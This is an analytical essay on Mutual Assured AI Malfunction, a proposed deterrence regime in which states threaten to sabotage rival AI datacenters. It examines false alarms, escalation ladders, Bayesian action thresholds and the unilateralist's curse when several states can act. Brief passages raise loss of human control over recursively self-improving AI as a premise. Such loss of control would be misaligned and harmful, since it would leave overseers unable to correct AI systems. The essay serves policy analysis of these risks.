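# False alarms and accidental escalation when several states can sabotage AI compute

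## How threats to sabotage AI datacenters are meant to deter

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that looks likely to give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else. They would mainly target AI compute, meaning the chips, datacenters and power supply that developers use to train and run AI systems.

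The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack on the other without being destroyed in return. But under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, whereas a state practicing MAIM would attack first, based on its own estimate of what a rival was about to achieve. Such estimates can be wrong, and several states can make them independently. Much of the debate therefore concerns mistaken sabotage of projects that posed no threat, and accidental escalation, in which a malfunction or misreading leads to a larger conflict that no government chose.

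### Why a state might fear a rival's lead

The argument starts from superintelligence, which Hendrycks and his co-authors define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later reply to critics, argues that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than any rival could counter them, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. It also argues that assurances would do little to help. Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American promise to use such a system only for peaceful purposes.

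The problem is urgent because of intelligence recursion, or fully automated AI research in which AI systems build their successors. The United States and China may be only months apart in AI, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that automated its research could turn a short lead into one that nobody could close. Strategists call it a breakout when a state moves from tolerated AI work to a decisive advantage before rivals can respond.

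The same state might also lose control of what it had built, since humans would have little oversight while AI systems designed other AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leading state would threaten its rivals' survival if it kept control of a superintelligence, and that the AI itself would threaten them if the state lost control. A rival therefore has reason for alarm whether or not it expects the leader to keep control, and even allies might worry about a loss of control.

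Critics dispute the premise that a lead would be decisive. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that China could probably steal an American model, and that a state without superintelligence could likely harden its nuclear forces enough to keep a credible deterrent. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps" and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would offer absolute hegemony. But he grants, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality. A government that expects a sudden and total shift of power may act on that belief even if it is false.

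### The ladder of sabotage

In the original proposal, a worried state's options form an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is espionage to find out what a rival is building. The next is covert sabotage to degrade the rival's project. If that fails, the state may turn to overt cyberattacks on datacenters or their power supply, and then to physical strikes on the datacenters. The top rung is wider hostilities, which can include threats against assets unrelated to AI.

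Hendrycks and Khoja think that capable states can already carry out the threats on the lower and middle rungs of the escalation ladder. Datacenters for the most advanced AI are too large and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 assessment warning that relatively cheap attacks could disable leading datacenters for months. Mazarr disputes that the threats at the top of the ladder are credible, because he thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Both views may be right, because delaying one project is much easier than ending a national program.

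*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines deterrence as imposing a cost on an action to make it less attractive. A state sets a red line to show the other side which action will trigger a response, and it makes a threat by credibly committing to impose the cost. The paper concludes that MAIM in its present form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that its attempt will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that the attempt will bring losses elsewhere whether or not it succeeds. Most of the MAIM ladder is denial, since the saboteur disables the project it fears, but threats against assets outside AI are punishment.

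Denial on its own may be a weak deterrent. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argued that a state that halts its own program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it might as well try. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that dominance is worth 100 units to a state, that trying uses resources worth 5, and that rivals would stop the attempt nine times in ten. Racing then yields an average of 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 units, against zero for holding back. In general, if V is the value of dominance, c the value of the resources used and q the probability that sabotage works, racing is worthwhile whenever (1 − q)V is greater than c. With these numbers, denial alone deters only if rivals succeed more than 95 percent of the time. If rivals also inflict a punishment worth 20 units each time they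 stop the project, the average falls to 5 − 0.9 × 20 = −13, and racing is no longer worthwhile. But punishment also extends the conflict beyond the AI project, so a mistaken punishment is likely to do more harm than a mistaken act of denial.

The calculation assumes that holding back is safe, which makes deterrence look stronger than it is. A state has even more reason to race if it expects that waiting would let its rival win. RAND researchers modeled the choice as a game, weighing the benefits of moving first against dangers that included loss of control and war between great powers. Their results suggested that incentives would continue to favor accelerated development.

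Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races despite the threat of sabotage. That state would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which leaves less for research. If rivals tie their most severe threats to intelligence recursion, the state has a reason to choose slower and less dangerous methods. And if it fortifies its datacenters while refusing to negotiate, others will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. This last inference is weaker than the others, since a state may also fortify its datacenters because it fears thieves or MAIM itself.

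### An attack that comes before the event

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM rests on preemption, whereas MAD rests on retaliation, and they compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Scholars of war usually distinguish preventive attacks, which forestall a future threat, from preemptive attacks, which forestall a blow the attacker believes is imminent. The MAIM debate tends to blur this distinction. Sabotage of an unfinished AI system is mostly preventive, because the system cannot yet strike anyone.

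Under MAD, a state with a secure second strike can retaliate even after absorbing an attack, so its leaders may treat an ambiguous warning with suspicion and wait for proof. Mazarr attributes the Cold War's stability to this guaranteed retaliation and argues that MAIM inverts the logic by making the first strike routine. A state that relied on MAIM and waited for proof might find that the breakout had already happened and that its rival could now block the attack. Its leaders would therefore have to decide whether to strike while the evidence was incomplete.

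Hendrycks and Khoja argue that objections drawn from MAD apply the wrong standard. They write that MAIM needs no retaliation, because projects are disrupted "whenever a rival perceives them as imminent threats". Nor does it need attribution, because the prospect of sabotage can discourage a racing state even if that state would never learn who was responsible. They also ask less of MAIM than of MAD, hoping that it will hold for some years, until states can move to a regime with better verification.

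The point about attribution holds for a state deciding whether to race, but it does not cover what happens after sabotage, when the victim will want to know whom to blame.

### Where error can enter

When state B builds a large new datacenter, state A must first observe what B is doing there, and the building is easier to see than the work inside it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliable observation is harder than *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, acknowledges. A's analysts must then judge whether they are seeing ordinary commercial work or the approach to a breakout, and Mazarr sees no obvious threshold between the two. Finally, A's leaders decide whether to sabotage the project and how severely. They can err by sabotaging ordinary commercial work or by ignoring a correct warning.

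When a training run fails or a datacenter loses power in B, B's officials have to work out whether the cause was a fault, a criminal or a foreign state, and if a state, which one. Covert sabotage makes this harder because it can resemble an ordinary failure. B's response then depends partly on how its leaders regard such attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja consider sabotage of a bid for dominance to be self-defense, and expect international norms to shift in that direction. Rehman and colleagues, writing for RAND, call the threat "unilateral and coercive". If B's leaders agree with Rehman and colleagues, or simply believe that their own project was harmless, they will see the sabotage as aggression and may retaliate on a higher rung of the escalation ladder than the one A chose.

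Two kinds of false alarm are possible. State A may wrongly conclude that state B is about to gain a decisive lead, or B may wrongly conclude that a particular rival has attacked it. The second can happen without the first. For example, a faulty cooling system in B could start a confrontation if B mistakes the fault for sabotage, even if A had never assessed B's progress. The two errors can also compound. If A sabotages a harmless project in the mistaken belief that B is about to gain a decisive lead, and B blames state C, then B and C are in conflict over an attack that C did not make.

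Under MAIM, each rival judges for itself, and rivals may respond differently to the same report. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

### The idea reaches the policy debate

On August 27, 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. He does not forecast when AGI will arrive. He assumes it is imminent or already exists and examines what Washington and Beijing would do in four phases: while both are pursuing it, when one is close to it, when only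 one has it, and when both do.

One of Stokes's nine recommendations is that the United States hold a scenario exercise "to test when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another is that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first. He also recommends a better system for tracking the inputs to AGI, and diplomatic channels with China for discussing AGI. Stokes does not assume that developing AGI would settle the contest, because a state would still have to convert it into wealth, power and influence, and could fail. He warns that the race could raise the risk of military conflict.

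The options Stokes describes roughly match the MAIM ladder. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as saying that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The French technology site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes him in translation as calling military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. His view of cyberattacks is a guess about how the victim would respond, and the victim might not know at first whether the intrusion was the whole attack.

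At an online event on September 3, Stokes added that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other bodies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. Chinese coverage followed within a day. The news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026) ran an article, also carried by the portals Sina and China.com, whose headline said an American think tank was proposing to attack Chinese datacenters and called the idea "reckless in the extreme". The headline went further than Stokes, who had asked officials to study and rehearse the option. The article itself, as reproduced by China.com (中华网), was more careful. It acknowledged that a think-tank report is not a decision of the US government, but argued that open discussion of military strikes still poisons the atmosphere and that technological competition is no reason to declare war. It also cited an American critic, William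 Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, who warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. A news site's reaction reveals little about official Chinese planning, but it does show how quickly a contingency study in one country can look like a threat in the other.

### Whether the danger comes from the threat or the race

The best-known warning about premature attack comes from the RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr. They argued that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity because it would be so hard to know when a rival's AI had reached the critical point, and that this could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

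In a September 2025 reply, Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could plausibly push states into early or miscalculated escalation, but they deny that MAIM is the cause. They argue that any race to superintelligence would create the same fear and the same temptation to escalate, and that escalation between rational states is unavoidable without cooperative measures. In their view, states without MAIM would still attack one another, but with no warning of what would provoke them. MAIM would manage the pressure to escalate through a known ladder of responses, continuing talks about red lines, and verification.

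Mazarr observes that neither the United States nor China seems so far to be considering preventive attack. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay ahead, and by most accounts Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which spreading and using AI matters as much as having the most capable model. If that is right, a doctrine of sabotage would introduce a danger that is now mostly absent. Mazarr proposes that the two governments formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, while dispersing, concealing and hardening their AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also see resilience as a way to deter conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, advise against hardening that rivals could read as a drastic escalation.

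People disagree about MAIM partly because it is both a forecast and a recommendation. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reconstructs it as a prediction that great powers will use force to stop a rival's project. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the proposal's advocates expect MAIM to become "the default regime" and also urge the United States to prepare for it. If the forecast is correct, the doctrine did not create the danger. The recommendation, however, is sound only if announcing and organizing the threat makes mistaken attacks rarer.

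Evidence of what governments plan when nobody has urged them to adopt MAIM would help decide between the two views. Hendrycks and Khoja expect cyber commands to routinely prepare attacks on rival datacenters. Records of such plans from before March 2025, or from states that took no interest in the proposal, would favor their account. Stokes's report is weak evidence for it, because he wrote after more than a year of public argument about sabotage. Proof that outsiders misjudge AI progress would not settle the question, since both sides already accept that poor intelligence is dangerous.

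A crisis game could test the recommendation. Its organizers could give every team the same ambiguous intelligence about a rival, give only some teams a declared ladder of sabotage, and count both the attacks on harmless projects and the breakouts that teams failed to stop. Teams with the ladder should make fewer mistaken attacks if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, and more if the RAND warning is correct. The organizers could test the dispute over hardening the same way, by telling some teams that their rival had begun to fortify its datacenters and seeing whether those teams became more or less willing to attack.

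## When one state should act on an uncertain warning

A state that watches a rival's AI project risks attacking a harmless project or failing to stop a dangerous one. How sure it should be before attacking depends on how reliable its warnings are and how much harm each mistake would do. Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis, and much of the mathematics for such decisions comes from medicine. The rest comes from signal detection theory, which researchers first developed for radar in the Second World War.

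### Hits, misses and false alarms

*Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) applies signal detection theory to intelligence analysis. A threat is either real or not, and the analyst either raises an alarm or stays quiet. The hit rate is the share of real threats that lead to an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which can be far higher.

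Evidence usually varies in strength, so analysts must choose how strong it has to be before they raise an alarm. If they accept weaker evidence, they catch more real threats but also flag more harmless projects. McClelland uses a measure called d′ to separate this choice from the accuracy of the sensor, which can be a machine or a team of analysts. d′ is the number of standard deviations between the sensor's average readings for real threats and for harmless cases.

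A hypothetical sensor might have a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well it separates real threats from harmless activity) of about 2.9. If its readings follow bell curves, analysts could cut the false-alarm rate to 1 percent by demanding stronger evidence, but the hit rate would fall to about 73 percent. They could instead raise the hit rate to 98 percent, but they would then flag 20 percent of harmless projects. Only a better sensor would reduce both errors at once. This is one reason *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes sufficient visibility on each side a condition for stable threats of sabotage.

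No calculation can determine the best balance between false alarms and missed threats. *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), a study of aviation security, calls that choice "an inherently subjective value judgment". People also change how much evidence they require after a well-known mistake. In 1987 the crew of the USS Stark did not treat an approaching Iraqi jet as hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. A year later, the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks the first error probably made commanders in the Persian Gulf more willing to risk the second. Two incidents cannot prove this, but experiments have repeatedly found that people shift their standards when the consequences of the two errors change. An intelligence service that had failed to foresee a rival's AI advance might likewise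 start raising alarms about projects it would once have ignored, even though its sensors were no better.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that a rival's project is a real threat. Let C be the cost of attacking a harmless project, and L the net loss that the state averts by attacking a real one, after subtracting the costs of the attack. Compared with doing nothing, an attack gains pL − (1 − p)C on average. This is positive when

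p > C/(C + L).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. Pauker and Kassirer derived the same formula for medical treatment. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2 percent of the projects a state watches are real threats and that it uses the sensor with a 90 percent hit rate and a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Out of 1,000 projects, the sensor raises an alarm for 18 of the 20 real threats and 49 of the 980 harmless projects. Only 18 of the 67 alarms are correct, so by Bayes' rule a single alarm raises the probability of a real threat from 2 percent to about 27 percent.

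If L is nine times C, the threshold is 10 percent and the state attacks, although 73 percent of such alarms are false. Acting on all 67 alarms would avert losses of 18 × 9C = 162C and cause losses of 49C through mistaken attacks. If L equals C, the threshold is 50 percent and the state holds back. Two governments that agree about the evidence could therefore make opposite decisions if they disagree about the ratio of L to C.

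A higher hit rate would hardly change the probability. McClelland gives the example of a drug test with the same base rate and false-alarm rate but a hit rate of 95 percent, and finds that a positive result is still right only 28 percent of the time. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the state cut its false-alarm rate to 1 percent and kept the same hit rate, an alarm would have a 65 percent chance of being correct.

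The example treats "real threat" as a single fact, but a sensor that detects progress in a datacenter covers only part of it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a rival of the United States may doubt whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival's leaders give these probabilities of 50, 60 and 30 percent, each assuming the ones before it, the combined probability is 9 percent, just below the threshold of 10 percent. Patell and Guest argue that modest reassurance might therefore be enough to prevent an attack. They also note that a government's intentions may change once it has the power to dominate others, which weakens this approach.

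### How the stakes and the type of attack change the threshold

The threshold falls as L grows. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state's survival is at stake. If so, L is very large and even a weak warning could justify an attack.

American officials have considered a very low threshold. In PBS's *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind reads a passage in which Vice President Dick Cheney discusses the possibility that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaida build a nuclear weapon. Cheney says a 1 percent chance should count as a certainty "in terms of our response". He may not have meant an attack, but a 1 percent threshold for attacking would mean that L was 99 times C. With a base rate of 2 percent, a state with that threshold would attack without waiting for an alarm. It would hold back only if it had a sensor that gave no alarm, which would lower the probability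 to about 0.2 percent.

A state should be more certain of a warning before acting on it if it doubts that sabotage would achieve much. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI hardware and algorithms would probably keep improving under a deterrence regime, so the regime would be temporary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that a state could eliminate a rival's program, and notes that the leading AI powers, China and the United States, both have nuclear weapons.

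To see how mere delay affects the threshold, suppose an attack brings the state losses of R whether or not the project is dangerous, a breakout would bring it losses of V, and sabotage averts a share e of V. Then C = R and L = eV − R, and the threshold simplifies to R/(eV). If V is ten times R and sabotage prevents the whole loss, the threshold is 10 percent. If sabotage only buys time and averts a quarter of the loss, the threshold rises to 40 percent and one alarm is no longer enough. If it averts less than a tenth, no amount of evidence would justify the attack. Delay can still be worth a good deal if the state uses the time to catch up or, as *Against racing to AGI* suggests, if researchers use it to solve technical safety problems.

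The same formula can give covert sabotage a lower threshold than a missile strike, even if sabotage achieves less, because its R is smaller. If sabotage has a tenth of the strike's R and averts a quarter of the loss, its threshold is only 4 percent. A state following the formula would make most of its mistaken attacks on the lower rungs of the MAIM escalation ladder, where R seems small. But R should include the chance that the victim retaliates on a higher rung, and leaders who ignore that chance will set the threshold too low.

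In the model of a nuclear standoff in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), fear of retaliation discourages a first strike. If π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy and D is the destruction that follows if it fails, the prize must be worth at least (1 − π)D/π to justify striking, leaving aside a fixed cost. With a 10 percent chance of success, that is nine times D. In the paper's model of a race to deploy artificial general intelligence, greater destruction does not discourage a player from moving first, because waiting does not make the catastrophe less likely. Sabotaging a nuclear power's datacenters is more like the standoff than the race in one respect, because the victim would still have its weapons and could retaliate.

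### Why two alarms may be no better than one

After one alarm in the example, the odds of a real threat are 18 to 49. A second sensor of the same quality is 18 times as likely to give an alarm for a real threat as for a harmless project (0.90/0.05). If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, a second alarm raises the odds to 324 to 49, a probability of about 87 percent. If the second sensor gives no alarm, the probability falls to about 4 percent, and a state with a 10 percent threshold should not attack.

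| Stakes | Action threshold | No reading (2%) | One alarm (27%) | Two independent alarms (87%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = C/9 | 90% | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |
| L = C | 50% | Hold back | Hold back | Attack |
| L = 9C | 10% | Hold back | Attack | Attack |
| L = 99C | 1% | Attack | Attack | Attack |

This assumes the sensors' errors are independent. If both sensors always respond to the same things, the second alarm adds no information and the probability stays at 27 percent. Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. Suppose the second sensor still catches 90 percent of real threats but also gives a false alarm half the time when the first has given one. The probability then rises only to about 40 percent, less than half what the state would calculate if it assumed independence.

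Nuclear warning systems combine satellites and radar partly to avoid errors with a common physical cause. Different kinds of sensor can still share an error if analysts interpret their data using the same mistaken assumption. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers consistently linked the capabilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, to American state power. An intelligence service that made this assumption too readily could count satellite images of a company's new datacenter and intercepted messages about its models as two separate signs of a government program. Adding a third source would not help if its analysts shared the assumption.

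### The value of waiting

So far the state has had to choose between attacking and doing nothing, but it can also keep watching. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease, for a doctor who can order another test. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat at once above the higher one. If the probability is between them, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

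The invented example shows how much a further test could help. Suppose L is nine times C and the state has received 67 alarms, 18 of them correct. Attacking every time would give a net gain of 113C. If the state instead waited for a second, independent alarm, it would avoid about 47 of the 49 mistaken attacks and miss about two of the 18 real threats. Its net gain would be about 143C. Waiting is therefore better, even though the first alarm had already passed the threshold for attack.

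This assumes that the state can still act after waiting. If there were more than about a 21 percent chance that a real breakout would be complete before the second reading arrived, the state would do better to attack at once. A short breakout time can therefore cause mistaken attacks even when the evidence and the stakes are unchanged. Breakout time matters less when the stakes are lower. If L equals C, one alarm does not justify an attack anyway, and the state loses nothing by continuing to watch.

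A state also needs time to respond. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst who must either alert a decision maker or wait to learn more, and includes the lead time an appropriate response requires. If sabotage takes six months to prepare, a warning that arrives three months before a breakout is too late, however accurate it is. States may prepare sabotage early so that they can wait longer before deciding whether to act, but the preparations could themselves alarm the rival.

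In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that military planners should not count on a clear warning. Both cases ended in surprise attacks, so they are good evidence that waiting for certainty can be disastrous, but they cannot show how often waiting prevented a needless war.

Nuclear programs are a closer comparison. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) modeled a state with imperfect information about a rival's attempt to build nuclear weapons. Without a nonproliferation deal, the state waits to attack until its rival seems about to succeed. Because chance determines when the program advances and when the state finds out, the model can produce both surprise proliferation and "mistaken" preventive wars. They also found that a program's progress, and intelligence estimates of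 it, explained most of the historical interactions between states seeking nuclear weapons and their potential attackers.

A state's suspicion can grow while it waits, even if no new evidence arrives. A hidden program with a 10 percent chance each year of reaching its final stage has a 41 percent chance of reaching it within five years. With AI, suspicion could grow in this way over months if officials believed that a rival was close to intelligence recursion but could not see inside its laboratories.

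Secrecy also affects how often real threats occur. In Debs and Monteiro's model (*Known Unknowns*, 2014), peace prevails when states can see each other's military investments perfectly, because the threat of preventive war deters large, rapid shifts in power. When a state can hide its investments, it may be tempted to present its rivals with a fait accompli, and rivals who know this may attack without conclusive evidence. The 2 percent base rate in the example therefore depends partly on what rivals think they can hide.

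### Whether leaders decide this way

The formula can show which beliefs and values would justify an attack, but it would predict attacks poorly, because leaders do not multiply probabilities by losses before they decide on war. Even doctors, who have had the formula for decades, seldom use it. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that the thresholds it gives have typically seemed implausibly far from those seen in practice. They suggest that people may weigh the harms of treatment differently from those of disease, or that researchers have applied the formula to the wrong cases.

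There is better evidence on how officials judge probabilities. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected more than 60,000 judgments from 1,894 national security officials, mostly by asking them how likely statements about world affairs were to be true. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true only 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Such overconfidence could lead officials to dismiss real dangers as well as believe in false ones.

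But officials tended to overestimate the chance that a statement was true. In an experiment, Friedman asked some officials how likely a statement was to be true and others how likely its opposite was, and their average answers added up to 110 percent instead of 100. Officials who ask only whether a datacenter is part of a breakout may therefore give a higher probability than officials who also consider ordinary commercial explanations. Friedman recommends comparing several hypotheses, and gives the example of the aluminum tubes that American analysts in 2002 thought Iraq wanted for nuclear centrifuges, when they were actually for conventional rockets.

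The survey measured quick intuitions rather than finished intelligence, and all the officials came from NATO countries and their partners. Professional analysis may be more cautious. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found the analysts underconfident. The survey's error rates also can't be applied directly to AI breakouts, because breakouts may be much rarer than true statements were in the survey.

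People often ignore base rates, which is a particular problem when the event is rare. In the example, an official who forgot that only 2 percent of projects were real threats, and assumed even odds before the alarm, would put the chance of a breakout after one alarm at 95 percent instead of 27 percent. If L equaled C, that mistake alone would lead the official to attack instead of holding back.

Training can reduce some of these errors. Friedman had a randomly chosen group of officials spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been, and their judgments became significantly more accurate. It is unclear how long the improvement lasts.

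Training cannot supply a base rate for AI breakouts, because none has ever happened. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which may make preventive war less likely. A leader who put the probability of a breakout at 0.1 percent before the alarm in the example would raise it to only about 2 percent afterward. A leader who started at 20 percent would raise it to 82 percent, and would attack even if L were no greater than C.

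## How the error rate changes when several states can act

Even if every government sets a sensible standard of proof, attacks may still happen too often. When several states can each sabotage a project without anyone's permission, one mistaken government is enough to cause an attack. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful act becomes more likely as more parties can each decide to take it alone.

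*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates the idea with a hypothetical in which twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth concludes that the release would do more good than harm and cools the planet anyway.

### Why the most mistaken party decides

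The model has N parties, each able to carry out some initiative alone. All of them want it to happen only if it serves the common good, and its true value, V*, is the same whoever acts. No party knows V*. Each forms an estimate equal to V* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and acts if the estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, a party mistakes a harmful initiative for a good one with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). The chance that at least one party does so is

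P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V* is −1. A single party would wrongly go ahead about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one party does so is about 50 percent with four parties and 58 percent with five.

As the group grows, the average of the estimates gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to rise further above it, and the party with the highest estimate decides what happens. This occurs even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. For sabotage, V* is the value of attacking a particular project, so the "optimist" is the government that values an attack most highly, which is often the one most alarmed by the project.

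The unilateralist's curse is milder when other states can undo the act. A cyberattack that delays a training run is easier to reverse than a missile strike, though the victim's retaliation may not be easy to reverse.

### Adding up the false alarms

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each state has a 5 percent chance every year of a false alarm strong enough to cross its action threshold. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one state attacks by mistake in a given year is 9.8 percent for two states, 14.3 percent for three and 22.6 percent for five. Over ten years, the chance is 40 percent for one state and about 79 percent for three. To keep the combined chance for five states at 5 percent a year, each would have to reduce its own to about 1 percent, since 1 − 0.95^(1/5) = 0.0102.

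This gives each state one chance of error a year, however many rivals it watches. The total risk is higher if the 5 percent applies to each foreign project a state watches. If the United States and China watch each other and three more states watch both, there are eight chances of error a year, and the combined risk of at least one error is 34 percent.

States also differ in how cautious they are. If four states each have a 1 percent chance of a mistaken attack and a fifth has a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one mistaken attack is 13.5 percent. Disarming all four cautious states would reduce it only to 10 percent. The number of capable states can therefore be misleading without some idea of how the least cautious one behaves.

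The states that can carry out sabotage may not be a random sample, either. Bostrom and colleagues note that parties who think an act is a bad idea may never develop the means to do it, so those who have the means may be inclined to use them. This is less of a concern if cyber commands routinely prepare such attacks, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

### When all the states make the same mistake

States may not err independently, because they can all read the same leaked memo or buy the same satellite image. If five equally cautious states share every error, their combined chance of a mistaken attack is 5 percent a year, the same as for one state, but all five act on each error.

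Both cases average one mistaken attacker every four years. If errors are independent, two or more states err together in only about 2 percent of years. A shared error leads all five states to attack at once, which the victim could easily mistake for a coordinated campaign. If the five differ in caution, a misleading image that is only mildly alarming will lead just the least cautious state to attack.

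Most real cases probably fall between fully shared and fully independent errors. If half of each state's 5 percent error rate comes from a common source and half from its own mistakes, the combined risk for five states is about 14 percent, compared with 5 percent if all errors are shared and 22.6 percent if all are independent.

Shared errors also make agreement between governments less useful as a check, as they do for two sensors in one country. Five alarmed governments may all be relying on the same forged document. They are more likely to notice this if they exchange the underlying evidence as well as their conclusions.

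### What extra watchers catch

When more states watch, they also miss fewer real breakouts. The table below extends the earlier example of 1,000 projects, 20 of them real threats, to several states with equally good sensors and independent errors. L, the loss averted by attacking a real threat, is again nine times C, the harm from a mistaken attack. The last column shows the combined gains and losses of all states, assuming each project is attacked at most once.

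| Who can trigger an attack | Mistaken attacks | Real threats missed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 49 | 2 | 113C |
| Any of two states | 96 | 0.2 | 83C |
| Any of three states | 140 | 0.02 | 40C |
| Any of five states | 222 | Almost none | −42C |
| Any of five, each with a 1% false-alarm rate | 49 | 0.03 | 131C |
| A majority of five states | 1 | 0.2 | 177C |

The second state catches nearly all the threats that the first one missed, so adding more states mostly adds mistakes. With five states, the group would do better if none of them ever attacked. This result depends on the ratio of L to C. If L were 99 times C, five states each acting on its own would do slightly better than one, with a net gain of 1,758C compared with 1,733C.

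The fifth row shows that the harm comes from states failing to adjust to one another. If each state demands stronger evidence, it catches fewer real threats on its own, about 73 percent, but five such states together miss almost none. A majority vote does even better, because three independent false alarms about the same project are very rare. Both advantages would disappear if all the states made the same errors. The vote would then make as many mistakes as one state acting alone, and the five stricter states would miss about a quarter of real threats.

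### The remedies, and whether rivals could use them

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for situations where any party can act alone. A party acting for the common good should make itself less likely to act, until the group as a whole would no longer be expected to act too often. It can do this by sharing data and reasoning with the others, discounting its own judgment, or obeying a rule about who decides.

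Parties can discount their own estimates without communicating, just as experienced bidders are cautious because they assume that winning means they probably overestimated the prize. In one version of the model, where true values and errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, a party should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two parties and 1 when there are four.

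Decision rules can work even when people disagree about the facts. Letting one arbitrarily chosen member decide, such as the tallest, would remove the group's bias toward action but wouldn't protect against that member's errors. A majority vote protects against both the bias and individual errors. Voluntary restraint also has a precedent. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference the following year.

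*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that perfectly rational altruists would not act on every favorable impression. A party's choice matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others probably had unfavorable impressions. The post gives the example of 15 parties whose impressions are right 75 percent of the time and who consider wrongly acting and wrongly holding back equally bad. Each should act on a favorable impression only about 15 percent of the time. By the post's formulas, this reduces the chance of a harmful act from 99 percent to about 43 percent. A majority vote would reduce it to about 2 percent.

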